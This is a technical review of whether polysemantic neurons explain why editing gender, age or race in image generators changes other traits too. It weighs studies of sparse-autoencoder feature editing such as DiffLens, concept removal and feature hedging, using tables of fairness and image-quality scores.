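The method creates an image that activates a chosen channel or feature, the target, as strongly as possible. It starts from a picture generated while amplifying the target, then makes 100 small changes to the compressed image, each intended to raise the target's activity. Extra penalties discourage patterns that look like noise. The method repeats this for up to three points in the denoising process, those where the target is most often among the most active, and compares the results with training images that activate the target.

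The method produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur for channel 25. The training images that activated the channel all showed animals, including dogs, cats and bears. Szokalski and Modrzejewski present the channel as an example of polysemanticity.

But a channel that responds to dogs, cats and bears might simply represent animals. Dravid and colleagues raise the same problem with a neuron for cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the concept is "mammal" and polysemantic if the concepts are individual species. For edits to faces, the broader concept is more useful. If a channel represented animals in general, changing it could turn a cat into a dog, but that wouldn't explain why changing someone's gender adds glasses. A channel that responded to both animals and, for example, staircases would be evidence of polysemanticity in the relevant sense.

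Their other example, channel 1214, produced butterfly-like shapes at one point in the denoising process and noise at two others. This doesn't establish a second concept either, because the optimisation may have failed. It pushed the channel's activity to 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5 in normal use, so the images may show little about what the channel usually does.

The sparse autoencoder features gave clearer pictures, including human figures, roses and waterfall foam. One feature consistently produced strokes from the top left to the bottom right. The training images that activated it shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture. Someone who saw only those images might well have called the feature polysemantic. A channel's top images could also seem unrelated but share a property that is easy to miss, so varied images are also weak evidence that a unit represents several concepts.

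The channels may also have looked worse because the optimisation was difficult. In early convolutional layers, Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear images of shapes and colours from individual channels without a sparse autoencoder. They explain that the method works better there because it has fewer convolutional layers to work back through, and these layers tend to add noise. This can't explain the difference between channels and features in the same layer, but it means an unclear image doesn't prove that a channel is polysemantic.

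The comparison was also small and qualitative. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features, then limited later tests to six of each that had given promising results. They judged the images by eye and illustrated their conclusions with selected examples, most from outside the first 30. Some raw channels looked fairly clear during tuning, including one that produced trees and hills and one that produced wood. The study provides reasonable evidence that sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret in this layer, but it can't be used to estimate what proportion of the channels are polysemantic.

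### Units that mix gender, age or race with something else

None of these studies counts the units that respond to both a sensitive attribute and an unrelated concept. The closest case, the earrings channel in StyleGAN2, is a single example of two related traits. The four studies of activation units also leave out the U-Net's bottleneck, where Haas and colleagues made their edits.

The first premise of the shared-neuron explanation is therefore plausible but poorly measured. Image generators contain some units that are close to monosemantic, including one for gender. They probably also contain many polysemantic units, especially among the neurons that don't recur across models. But there is no evidence yet that gender, age and race depend on the polysemantic units rather than the nearly monosemantic ones.

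Researchers could test for polysemantic units in StyleGAN2 by changing each of the 6,048 channel settings in turn, over many faces, and measuring the effect on gender, age, race and many other traits. Some of those other traits should be uncorrelated with the sensitive attributes in the training photographs, as background colour may be. A channel that changed both gender and background colour would be much better evidence that polysemantic neurons explain the entanglement than one that changed gender and earrings. The same measurements at a U-Net's bottleneck would show whether the result extends to diffusion models.

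## What happens when neurons or separated features are edited

If shared neurons cause the side effects of editing, editing separated features should cause fewer side effects than editing raw neurons. Researchers can compare the two without first counting polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues made this comparison with DiffLens, a method for balancing gender, age and race in generated faces, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025.

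### How DiffLens edits a face

DiffLens works at the U-Net's bottleneck. Shi and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion and to P2, a face generator that takes no prompts and was trained on celebrity photographs.

The first stage trains a sparse autoencoder. If h is the list of activations at the bottleneck, the autoencoder computes

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec s + b

Multiplying by W_enc gives a score for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a sum of k directions, each multiplied by its score, plus a learned offset b. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The dictionary has 4,096 features for P2, with k = 32, and 5,120 features for Stable Diffusion. The training activations came from 35,000 generated images for P2 and 100,000 for Stable Diffusion. Each model uses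 one autoencoder for all denoising steps.

The second stage finds the features that matter for an attribute such as gender. Shi and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict gender from the bottleneck activations. They then scored each feature with integrated gradients, a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs:

Sᵢ = (sᵢ − s⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s⁰ + α(s − s⁰))/∂sᵢ dα

Here F is the predicted probability of a class such as "male", and s⁰ is a baseline, which for P2 has every feature at zero. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together from the baseline to their real values. The integral averages how sensitive the prediction is to feature i along this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by how far feature i moved. The scores of all the features add up to the total change in the prediction. DiffLens sums each feature's scores over 1,000 generated images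 and all denoising steps, then keeps the 30 features with the highest totals.

The classifier is linear, apart from the final conversion into a probability. A feature therefore scores highly if it is often strongly active and points the same way as the classifier's gender direction. If the classifier has learned to associate glasses with being male, features for glasses can reach the top 30. The edit will then strengthen them, even if the autoencoder has separated them well from gender.

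In the third stage, DiffLens multiplies each selected feature by a number β, between 1.4 and 1.5 for gender, and adds only the resulting difference to the original activations:

h′ = h + (β − 1) Σ sᵢfᵢ

The sum covers the 30 selected features, and fᵢ is the direction of feature i. Adding the difference preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This is useful because replacing P2's activations with their unedited reconstruction alone changed the images, giving a CLIP-I of 0.9516.

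The formula also shows that DiffLens doesn't avoid polysemantic neurons. Each fᵢ is a pattern across many neurons, so the edit adds a single vector that can change all of them. This vector varies from face to face, unlike a fixed gender direction, because a feature that is inactive for a given face stays at zero whatever β is.

### Raw neurons and separated features compared

Shi and colleagues also tested versions of DiffLens that edit raw neurons instead of features, or that choose the most active neurons or features instead of using attribution. The results below are for gender in P2. The gender split follows from FD and doesn't show which gender is more common.

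| What they edited | How they chose it | FD | Implied gender split | FID | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.226 | 66 to 34 | 33.38 | – |
| Raw neurons | Activation | 0.190 | 63 to 37 | 34.27 | 0.8060 |
| SAE features | Activation | 0.303 | 71 to 29 | 32.70 | 0.9386 |
| Raw neurons | Attribution | 0.072 | 55 to 45 | 41.68 | 0.8597 |
| SAE features (DiffLens) | Attribution | 0.002 | 50 to 50 | 31.93 | 0.9479 |

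Editing separated features damaged the images less than editing raw neurons did. With either method of choosing what to edit, features gave much higher CLIP-I and lower FID. Editing the most active raw neurons worked especially badly, changing the gender split by only about three points while giving the lowest CLIP-I in the table.

Most of the improvement in balance came from using attribution to choose what to edit. This lowered FD from 0.190 to 0.072 for raw neurons and from 0.303 to 0.002 for separated features. Separating the features was not enough on its own, because editing the most active ones left the faces less balanced than no edit.

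This is what we would expect if raw neurons mix gender with other concepts. But editing raw neurons could damage the image even if every neuron were monosemantic. Suppose one neuron represents stubble and another a square jaw, and the two usually activate together. Turning up only one gives the later layers a combination that was rare in training. Editing a feature that covers both neurons would turn them up together.

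Shi and colleagues also don't report whether they edited raw neurons and features with equal strength, so the raw neurons may have been edited more strongly. If strengthening an edit steadily makes more faces look male, the two genders will balance at some strength, so part of the difference in FD between 0.072 and 0.002 could come from how the strength was tuned. A fairer test would adjust each edit until it changed the same number of faces from female to male, then compare everything else that changed.

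Using 10 features instead of 30 made little difference, with an FD of 0.003 and a CLIP-I of 0.9446. A more accurate autoencoder did not give better edits either. Raising k from 32 to 128 brought reconstructed images closer to the originals but lowered CLIP-I after gender balancing from 0.9479 to 0.9113.

### A dense direction in the same layer

A comparison with raw neurons can't show that an editor needs separated features, because an editor can also use learned vectors. Latent Editing, the method of Kwon, Jeong and Uh, learns one for each class, such as "male" or "old", and adds a multiple of it to the bottleneck. Each vector is dense, meaning it can change every neuron, and finding it requires no sparse autoencoder. According to Shi and colleagues, this kind of edit to the whole internal state should go wrong because the neurons are polysemantic.

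They compared the two methods on 10,000 images from P2 for each attribute. The table also includes H-Distribution, which uses a classifier at the bottleneck to guide generation towards the target shares. Each cell gives FD, then CLIP-I.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.718 |
| Latent Editing | 0.003 / 0.9474 | 0.606 / 0.9092 | 0.317 / 0.9081 |
| H-Distribution | 0.048 / 0.9440 | 0.511 / 0.8594 | 0.494 / 0.8762 |
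| DiffLens | 0.002 / 0.9479 | 0.401 / 0.9414 | 0.447 / 0.9111 |

Latent Editing and DiffLens balanced gender equally well. The difference between their FDs, 0.002 and 0.003, is negligible because even a perfectly balanced generator would typically have an FD of about 0.006 on 10,000 images by chance. Their CLIP-I scores are almost identical, and Latent Editing had the better FID (29.85 against 31.93). If polysemantic neurons made dense edits much less precise, Latent Editing should have changed the images more than DiffLens for the same shift in gender, but by these measures it didn't.

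Latent Editing also balanced race better than DiffLens, with an FD of 0.317 against 0.447, though it changed the images slightly more. Shi and colleagues suggest that results for race are less stable because race is hard to evaluate and the training data may be imbalanced.

DiffLens did much better on age, where Latent Editing left the faces slightly less balanced than before. Separated features may have helped, but the two methods also treated the three age classes differently. DiffLens selected one class at random for each batch. If that class was "old", it multiplied the features for "old" by three; otherwise it left the images unchanged. Latent Editing used a learned vector for each class.

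Shi and colleagues reply that Latent Editing can produce unrealistic images despite its good scores. Their pictures support this, including one of a face that gained signs of old age when it was edited to look male. They also varied the gender ratio from nearly all female to nearly all male. Latent Editing and H-Distribution worked well near an even split, but at extreme ratios their image quality and similarity to the originals fell more than DiffLens's did.

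Artefacts in a few pictures would barely affect FID over 10,000 images, so a method can produce them and still score well overall. But the reply doesn't report how many images each method damaged or show that polysemantic neurons caused the damage. A fixed vector pushes every face by the same amount, including faces that already look male, so a strong edit may push some of them too far even if the neurons were monosemantic.

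A direction can also edit an attribute without matching the one that a sparse autoencoder finds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared directions for editing text embeddings from a sparse autoencoder with directions from a method that needs no training. For both a smile and an anime style, the two directions had a cosine similarity close to zero. Two perpendicular directions can both add a smile if each points partly along whatever direction the network uses to represent one. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but a unit step along either moves the activations by 0.71 along (1, 0).

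*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues for sparse directions because raw text embeddings mix concepts and can change a person's identity. But its autoencoder also works on text embeddings, so its results aren't evidence about neurons in the image network.

### Four occupations in Stable Diffusion

DiffLens does better on Stable Diffusion, but the results come from only four prompts. Shi and colleagues asked for faces of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, generated 500 images of each, and averaged the results. This comparison adds Latent Direction, which learns dense vectors at the bottleneck, and Finetuning, which changes the model's weights. Each cell again gives FD, then CLIP-I.

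| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 / 0.8253 | 0.682 / 0.8527 | 0.524 / 0.8804 |
| H-Distribution | 0.222 / 0.8475 | 0.506 / 0.8345 | 0.544 / 0.8255 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 / 0.8058 | 0.052 / 0.8151 | 0.175 / 0.8211 |
| Finetuning | 0.050 / 0.8779 | 0.746 / 0.8779 | 0.198 / 0.8779 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 / 0.8501 | 0.049 / 0.8778 | 0.401 / 0.9096 |

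Latent Editing no longer matched DiffLens on gender. It only reduced FD from 0.564 to 0.408, and its edited images were less similar to the originals.

The comparison on age is more useful because Latent Direction and DiffLens both came close to equal shares. Their FD was almost the same, but DiffLens had a CLIP-I of 0.8778, compared with 0.8151 for Latent Direction. This is the best evidence in these experiments that editing separated features changes less of the image than adding a dense direction. On race, DiffLens again had the higher CLIP-I, but it left much more of the skew, so some of its advantage may come from making smaller changes.

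For gender, Finetuning balanced the images about as well as DiffLens and kept them more similar to the originals, without using a sparse autoencoder.

The FID scores are harder to interpret because the reference images were FFHQ portraits, while the prompts asked for people in four specific jobs. DiffLens lowered FID from 120.06 to 99.17 when it balanced age, while Latent Editing raised it to 200.90. A lower FID could mean that the images looked more like ordinary portraits without being better pictures of firefighters or nurses.

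### The spillover that CLIP-I misses

None of these scores shows which attributes changed by accident, because even CLIP-I combines all changes into one number. For example, a gender edit that adds glasses to every face could get the same CLIP-I score as one that slightly changes every background, but only the first edit links gender to glasses.

The averages also include faces that needed no change. To balance gender in P2, a method had to change the gender of only about 16 in every 100 faces. Large side effects in those 16 could make little difference to an average over all 100.

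Shi and colleagues' evaluation classifier labels gender, age and race, so they could have measured some of the spillover by comparing the age and race of each face before and after a gender edit. Measuring changes in glasses would have required another classifier. Instead, they show selected examples in which DiffLens preserves glasses and smiles. These examples are consistent with less spillover, but we can't tell from them how often it occurs.

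### Excluding shared coordinates in StyleGAN2

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, did measure changes in named attributes. They edited StyleGAN2's latent code, whose coordinates they call channels, without using a sparse autoencoder. To change gender but not glasses, smiling or age, they used the following procedure:

1. Train a small network for each attribute to predict it from a latent code, using only 30 examples per class.
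2. Calculate the gradient of the gender score, which shows how much the score changes with each coordinate.
3. Calculate the same gradient for glasses, smiling and age, and find the coordinates with the largest values for each, ignoring their signs.
4. Set those coordinates to zero in the gender direction.
5. Take a step in the remaining direction, then repeat the calculation from the new code.

In an invented example, a code has four coordinates. The gender gradient is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and the glasses gradient is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.3). Near the starting code, a step along the gender gradient raises the gender score by 0.87 and the glasses score by 0.54. The third coordinate contributes most of the change in the glasses score. If we exclude it from the step, the two increases become 0.62 and 0.14. The glasses score now rises by 0.23 for each unit increase in the gender score, down from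 0.62.

In a StyleGAN2 example, the original gender edit also changed glasses, smiling and age. When the coordinates important to those three attributes were excluded, only gender changed. The exclusions were large, because the method used 100 coordinates per attribute and allowed 50 to 250.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues then tested the method on 3,000 faces close to the classifiers' boundaries. They edited each face until its label for the target attribute changed. An edit counted as correct only if the labels for the other three attributes stayed the same.

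| Method | Gender | Smiling | Glasses | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight directions from Shen and colleagues | 59% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| Single channels from *StyleSpace Analysis* | 8% | 74% | 35% | 0.3% |
| Excluding shared coordinates | 69% | 93% | 66% | 61% |

Excluding coordinates gave the best result for every attribute, but almost a third of the gender edits still failed or changed another label. The test was demanding because even a small change can flip the label of a face near a boundary.

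The gender channel that Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found changed gender with few side effects, but it scored low here, usually failing to change the classifier's label. A nearly monosemantic channel may therefore control only some of the features a classifier uses to label gender.

Some coordinates affect both gender and glasses, and removing them from the edit reduces spillover. But gender still changed without them, so they weren't essential to changing it. The original direction included them because they raised the gender score, even though other coordinates could change gender with fewer side effects. The method's success therefore doesn't show by itself that shared units cause spillover.

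Chen, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the direction included the extra coordinates because of bias learned from the training data, such as the link between age and glasses. They also noticed that excluding random coordinates occasionally separated the attributes. To test the role of shared coordinates, we would need a control that repeatedly excludes the same number of coordinates at random and changes gender by the same amount.

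### Side effects from separated features

Some edits to separated features also go wrong. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) studied methods that remove an object from Stable Diffusion's pictures by multiplying the object's autoencoder features by a negative number. When they tried this with horses, large negative multipliers caused severe visual artefacts, while smaller ones left horses in the picture.

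They traced the artefacts to activations outside the model's normal range. After an edit of typical strength, the activations had a wider and flatter distribution than usual. They then tried using the features only to locate the object in the image, and replaced the activations there with activations from other parts of the same image. This produced cleaner results than changing the features, even though both approaches used the same autoencoders to recognise the object.

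A feature can therefore identify a concept well but control it poorly. The damage from editing raw neurons in the DiffLens ablation may also have come from moving activations out of their normal range, whether or not the neurons were polysemantic. DiffLens's gender edit was mild by comparison, increasing features by only 40 to 50%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that image quality declines with stronger edits.

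The DiffLens experiments did not test single features, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in diffusion transformers in *D-Scope*. Their benchmark has 1,000 cases, such as making a dress red. For each case, they used the written request to choose one autoencoder feature, then added its direction only in the region to be edited, such as the dress. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same.

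These edits were compared with a dense direction calculated from the activations for both the original and the desired image. The single feature achieved at most 86% of the dense direction's improvement in how well the edited region matched the request. This shows that dense edits can work well in transformers, but not that they are better in ordinary use, because the dense direction had the advantage of using activations from the desired image.

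Restricting the edit to the dress still changed other parts of the picture. In one example, doubling the edit's strength nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the dress itself. Xu and colleagues also tried choosing features by the difference between "red dress" and "dress", which should favour features for the colour over features for the clothing. This improved the match to the request on average but didn't consistently reduce changes elsewhere. None of the cases tested whether changing a person's gender also changes their age or whether they wear glasses.

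### Does removing concepts show that polysemantic neurons cause damage?

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Acupuncturist* that methods which target neurons can't remove a concept precisely, because each neuron may represent several concepts, and that this often reduces image quality. Their method, ConceptACP, uses sparse autoencoder features instead.

To remove churches, for example, ConceptACP compares each feature's average activity for prompts with and without churches. It multiplies the most relevant features by negative numbers and records the edited attention block's output. It then trains the block to produce the same output without the autoencoder. The final edit therefore changes the block's weights, not just a few separate features.

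Xiahou and colleagues compared methods on four targets: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The table gives the average percentage of images from which each method removed the target, followed by FID. Here FID compares images generated from unrelated prompts before and after the edit, so a lower score means less unintended change.

| Method | What it changes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL |
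|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | Individual weights | 51% / 81.09 | 78% / 197.32 |
| SAeUron | Autoencoder features during generation | 97% / 266.78 | 42% / 47.38 |
| ConceptACP | One attention block, using edited features as a guide | 95% / 82.29 | 89% / 43.35 |
| UCE | Attention weights, without an autoencoder | 66% / 65.09 | 45% / 96.73 |

In SDXL, ConceptPrune did far more damage to unrelated pictures than either method that used autoencoder features, which fits their argument. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, ConceptPrune and ConceptACP had almost the same FID, although ConceptACP removed the targets much more often. SAeUron had an FID more than three times as high as either, even though it edits separated features. The damage therefore depends on more than whether a method edits neurons or separated features.

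The experiments also don't test whether polysemanticity is the cause. Xiahou and colleagues never measure how many concepts the affected neurons represent. ConceptPrune, their example of a neuron-level method, selects individual weights, not neurons. Its higher FID in SDXL could come from removing too many weights, or weights the model needs for all its images.

The researchers compare autoencoder features before and after removal, using a score that combines changes to the target's features with preservation of unrelated ones. It averaged 0.58 for ConceptPrune and 0.90 for ConceptACP. The researchers acknowledge that such scores may favour methods that use autoencoders. ConceptPrune's lower score shows that it disturbed unrelated features, but doesn't show that polysemantic neurons were the cause.

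A better test would compare neurons that respond only to churches with neurons that also respond to something unrelated. Researchers could suppress each group until churches disappeared equally often, then compare the effects on unrelated pictures. If polysemantic neurons cause the side effects, suppressing the second group should damage those pictures more, especially pictures of the other things those neurons respond to.

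ConceptACP also had a side effect: it sometimes removed the whole person when it removed nudity. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this partly to strong suppression, but mainly to their method not specifying what should replace nudity, so the model may avoid drawing a person at all. They recommend weaker suppression, which suggests that the strength of an edit can affect spillover even after an autoencoder has separated the features.

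## Does the coupling remain once features are separated?

If polysemantic neurons were the only reason gender, age and glasses change together, these attributes should stop changing together once each concept has its own feature. An editor could then strengthen the features for male faces without changing anything else.

Separating features does not remove the coupling in unedited faces. If a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations well, the later layers receive almost the same input as before. When Shi and colleagues ran the P2 face model on reconstructed activations, the faces looked almost identical to the originals. If men wore glasses more often than women in the original sample, they would still do so in the new one. Output skew and sample association therefore remain, and the only open question is whether edit spillover does too.

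Entries in the autoencoder's dictionary may not match the features the generator represents, so this section uses "entry" for the former and "feature" for the latter.

### What the entries in DiffLens represent

Shi and colleagues examined some of the entries DiffLens selected by hand, comparing their effects on the same faces. Gender was spread over several entries, including one for short hair and one for a moustache. An entry for a side pose was associated with both age and gender. Shi and colleagues explain that this pose often appears in images of older men, and link it to conventions in photography, where men tend to appear in more dynamic or indirect poses and women tend to look younger and more polished. Edits for race often changed the hairstyle too, for example to short hair when a face moved towards the black class.

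Gender is spread over hair and facial hair partly because of how it is defined. Shi and colleagues call it a compound concept. The classifier labels faces from the image alone, so an edit can't change the label without changing something visible. We could call a change in hair length a side effect or part of what makes the face look male, and separating the features better won't settle which is right. The nearly clean gender channel in StyleGAN2 fits this view, because it changed little else but usually failed to change the label.

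The side pose is a clearer case of coupling, since turning the head doesn't make anyone older or more male. But the entry could still represent a single concept, pose. If older men often appear from the side, DiffLens could select that entry for both age and gender, just as it could select one for glasses.

Other examples suggest that the traits can be changed separately. Shi and colleagues show they can control gender independently of the side pose, short hair and smiling. If so, someone editing an image could avoid changing the pose by leaving its entry out of the edit. When they made faces younger or older, the hairstyle and expression stayed the same in all three examples, and so did one person's earrings. In two other examples, they strengthened the "male" and "old" entries together and report that neither edit interfered with the other.

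These are all selected pictures, without counts. "Male" and "old" are also an easy pair to edit together. Older men are a common combination, so a male entry that also aged the face would help the combined edit. Making a face older and more female would be a harder test.

Separation looks weakest for race, although the strength of the edits may be partly responsible. To balance P2's output, Shi and colleagues multiplied the entries for the black class by 5, compared with about 1.5 for gender. They also say that precisely identifying some racial features remains a problem.

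### Nearly perpendicular entries can still mix concepts

Shi and colleagues report the cosine similarity between pairs of their entries as evidence that the entries are monosemantic. The similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.04 and had a maximum of 0.17. They make only a modest claim based on these numbers and caution that the entries may not fully match human concepts.

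Even the modest claim is hard to support, because raw neurons do better on this test. Each neuron's direction is 1 at its own position and 0 everywhere else, so any two neurons have a cosine similarity of exactly 0. This is true even of polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responded to lipstick and wild boars.

Random directions also have low similarity to one another, though they represent nothing in particular. For 4,096 random directions in a layer of 512 neurons, the average absolute similarity would be about 0.035 and the maximum about 0.23. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe one assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that a layer has room for many almost perpendicular directions. We would therefore expect low similarity whether or not the separation worked.

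The measure compares directions with one another, not with concepts, so it can miss an entry that mixes two concepts. Suppose a layer has perpendicular features for male, glasses and smiling. An entry at (0.71, 0.71, 0) mixes male and glasses equally, while one at (0, 0, 1) represents only smiling. The cosine similarity between these two entries is 0.

Low similarity between entries also doesn't show that they are active independently. In the earlier example with separate neurons for gender and glasses, 60% of men and 20% of women wore glasses. If half the faces are male, the correlation between the neurons' activations is about 0.41, even though their directions are perpendicular. To find this kind of link in DiffLens, researchers would need to record which entries are active in the same faces. To find out what the entries mean, they would need to change one entry at a time and measure many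 traits.

### "Human + male" in CLIP

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that separated features for gender may still contain something besides gender. They studied CLIP's image embeddings, not an image generator. Their method, Select-and-Project, removes gender from an embedding as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries on the embeddings of about 37 million images.
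2. Choose the 16 entries that best reflect gender, for example those whose values differ most between images of men and women.
3. Train a classifier to predict gender from those 16 values.
4. Use the classifier's weights to combine the 16 directions into one.
5. Subtract each embedding's component along that direction.

According to the paper, steps 3 and 4 are included because the autoencoder learns composites such as "human + male" and "human + female" rather than pure "male" and "female" features. The "human" part includes information about things like hair.

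Suppose the two composite directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first number represents "human" and the second represents gender. Removing both directions removes everything, including "human". Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 2), which is gender alone, so removing only that direction leaves "human" intact.

The test was a search of CelebA images by hair colour. The KL score measures how much the gender mix among the 500 best matches differs from the mix in the dataset, so lower is better. The hair score measures how well the embeddings still identify hair colour in the group where they do worst, such as blonde women. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

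| What they removed | KL | Hair score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| The 16 entries' contribution to the reconstruction | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| All 16 directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| One weighted combination of the 16 | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| A gender direction learned from the whole embedding | 0.146 | 0.754 |

The weighted combination preserved nearly all the information about hair, as we would expect from composites. But it lowered KL only to 0.079, compared with 0.035 when all 16 directions were removed, and so lost more than half of the reduction in gender bias. That could happen without composites, because if blonde hair is more common among women, an embedding that keeps hair colour also keeps a clue to gender. Bărbălau and colleagues present the composites as an intuition behind the method and don't measure what the 16 entries contain.

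The last row supports separating features. A direction learned from the whole embedding made the gender mix worse, while one restricted to 16 entries improved it. Bărbălau and colleagues argue that the restriction stops the classifier from relying on unrelated traits that correlate with gender. The restriction only works if the chosen entries don't contain those traits.

Bărbălau and colleagues searched FairFace, a more balanced set of over 100,000 faces, for stereotypes such as "burglar". Their method lowered KL from 0.130 to 0.048, while ordinary use of a sparse autoencoder lowered it to 0.057. The 0.048 appears to come from removing all 16 directions, so it doesn't test the weighting. FairFace also has no labels for hair, so we can't tell what else the method removed. Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one bias can strengthen another, a problem they didn't address.

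For a generator trained only on faces, "human" matters less because it is present in every image and the autoencoder can store it in its fixed offset. Composites such as "old + male" would be a bigger problem.

### How a dictionary merges traits that the network keeps apart

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an autoencoder can itself combine correlated features when its dictionary has too few entries to represent them separately.

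Suppose a layer has perpendicular features for male, (1, 0), and glasses, (0, 1). Of 100 faces, 60 are women without glasses, at (0, 0), 30 are men without glasses, at (1, 0), and 10 are men with glasses, at (1, 1). An autoencoder with one entry has to choose a single direction. If it has no offset and uses the same direction to read and write, these are its total squared errors:

| Entry | Men without glasses | Men with glasses | Total |
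|---|---|---|---|
| Male only, (1, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Male and some glasses, (0.96, 0.29) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |

The mixed entry has the lower error, so training favours it, but strengthening it adds glasses as well as making the face more male. The same correlation can cause a similar problem for an editor who subtracts the average for women from the average for men, which here gives (1, 0.25).

Chanin and colleagues found that an autoencoder entry can mix correlated features, which they call hedging. They trained autoencoders with one entry on two artificial features. When the features were independent, the entry represented only one of them. When the second could appear only alongside the first, the entry contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the second was just more common alongside the first, the entry mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under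 a strong one. When the features tended not to appear together, the entry mixed them with opposite signs, even under a stronger penalty.

However, the autoencoder separated positively or negatively correlated features when its dictionary had an entry for each one, so correlation wasn't enough to cause merging. In a language model, hedging fell as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 entries but never disappeared.

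We don't know whether the 4,096 entries DiffLens used for P2 were enough. Accurate reconstruction wouldn't settle this, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while leaving most of its entries unused. Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders on diffusion transformers for D-Scope, and one of them explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations but used only 1.5% of its entries.

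A wider dictionary can cause a different problem. Suppose the autoencoder has two entries for the same 100 faces. If one entry represents male and the other glasses, men with glasses activate both, and the faces need 50 activations in total. The autoencoder could instead learn one entry, (1, 0), that activates only for men without glasses, and another, (0.71, 0.71), that activates for men with glasses. This still reconstructs the faces perfectly and needs only 40 activations, so pressure for sparsity favours it. Strengthening the "glasses" entry then also makes a face more male, while strengthening the "male" entry has no effect on men with glasses.

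Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. In their example from language models, an entry for US cities doesn't activate for New York and Detroit because more specific entries activate instead. Absorption requires one feature to imply another, as glasses imply male in this invented sample. Among real faces, moustaches come closer to implying male than glasses do. DiffLens's moustache entry could therefore contain other male traits, and we couldn't tell from the faces that activate it most, because nearly all of them would be men either way.

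A dictionary can combine even independent traits in a single entry. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. Similarly, a dictionary for faces could have six entries for the combinations of two genders and three ages, including "old man". Strengthening that entry would change both age and gender, even if the traits were uncorrelated and every neuron were monosemantic.

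Leask and colleagues found evidence of such combinations in language models. When they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, an entry for Einstein split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. They also compared GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and found that some entries in the larger dictionaries captured information missing from the smaller ones, while others recombined information already there. They conclude that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce one correct set of units, and recommend choosing a size that suits the task. A count of DiffLens entries that link age to gender would therefore depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

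### Associations between separate features

Even perfectly separated features can influence one another as the generator computes the picture. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced such links in FLUX.1[schnell], a fast version of the FLUX.1 diffusion transformer. To estimate how much each earlier feature raises or lowers a later one, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

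The model often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues found a feature that is active on red regions of any object. Features on the words "stop sign" raised its activity and features for "white" lowered it, but the "stop sign" features usually had the stronger effect. The model has separate features for the object and the colour, and the two are associated because the object's features activate the colour's.

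The test used eight prompts with 30 starting noises each and compared the unedited model with several edits. Each edit multiplied the activations of selected features by −80. One edit changed only the red feature, and the others changed four features each.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
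| Red, plus three most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red, plus three most specific to the prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red, plus three often active with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, plus three that feed it | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Suppressing the red feature alone left 44% of the objects red. Also suppressing three features that feed into it removed nearly all the red but destroyed more objects. The difference in success between the last two rows isn't statistically significant, and a single annotator labelled the images. Two other transformers gave results in the same direction, as judged by a vision-language model.

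All 30 attempts to make a strawberry blue with this edit destroyed the fruit. Mazur and colleagues suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. Removing facial hair from a male face might cause a similar problem if the generator relies on facial hair to make the face look male.

An association between "old" and "glasses" could work like the one between stop signs and red, but these experiments didn't cover people's age, gender or race. The traced links are also incomplete. For features on the image side, earlier features accounted for only 46% of the signal on average, and reconstruction and truncation errors for another 30%. The case studies came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features, so they don't show how common such links are.

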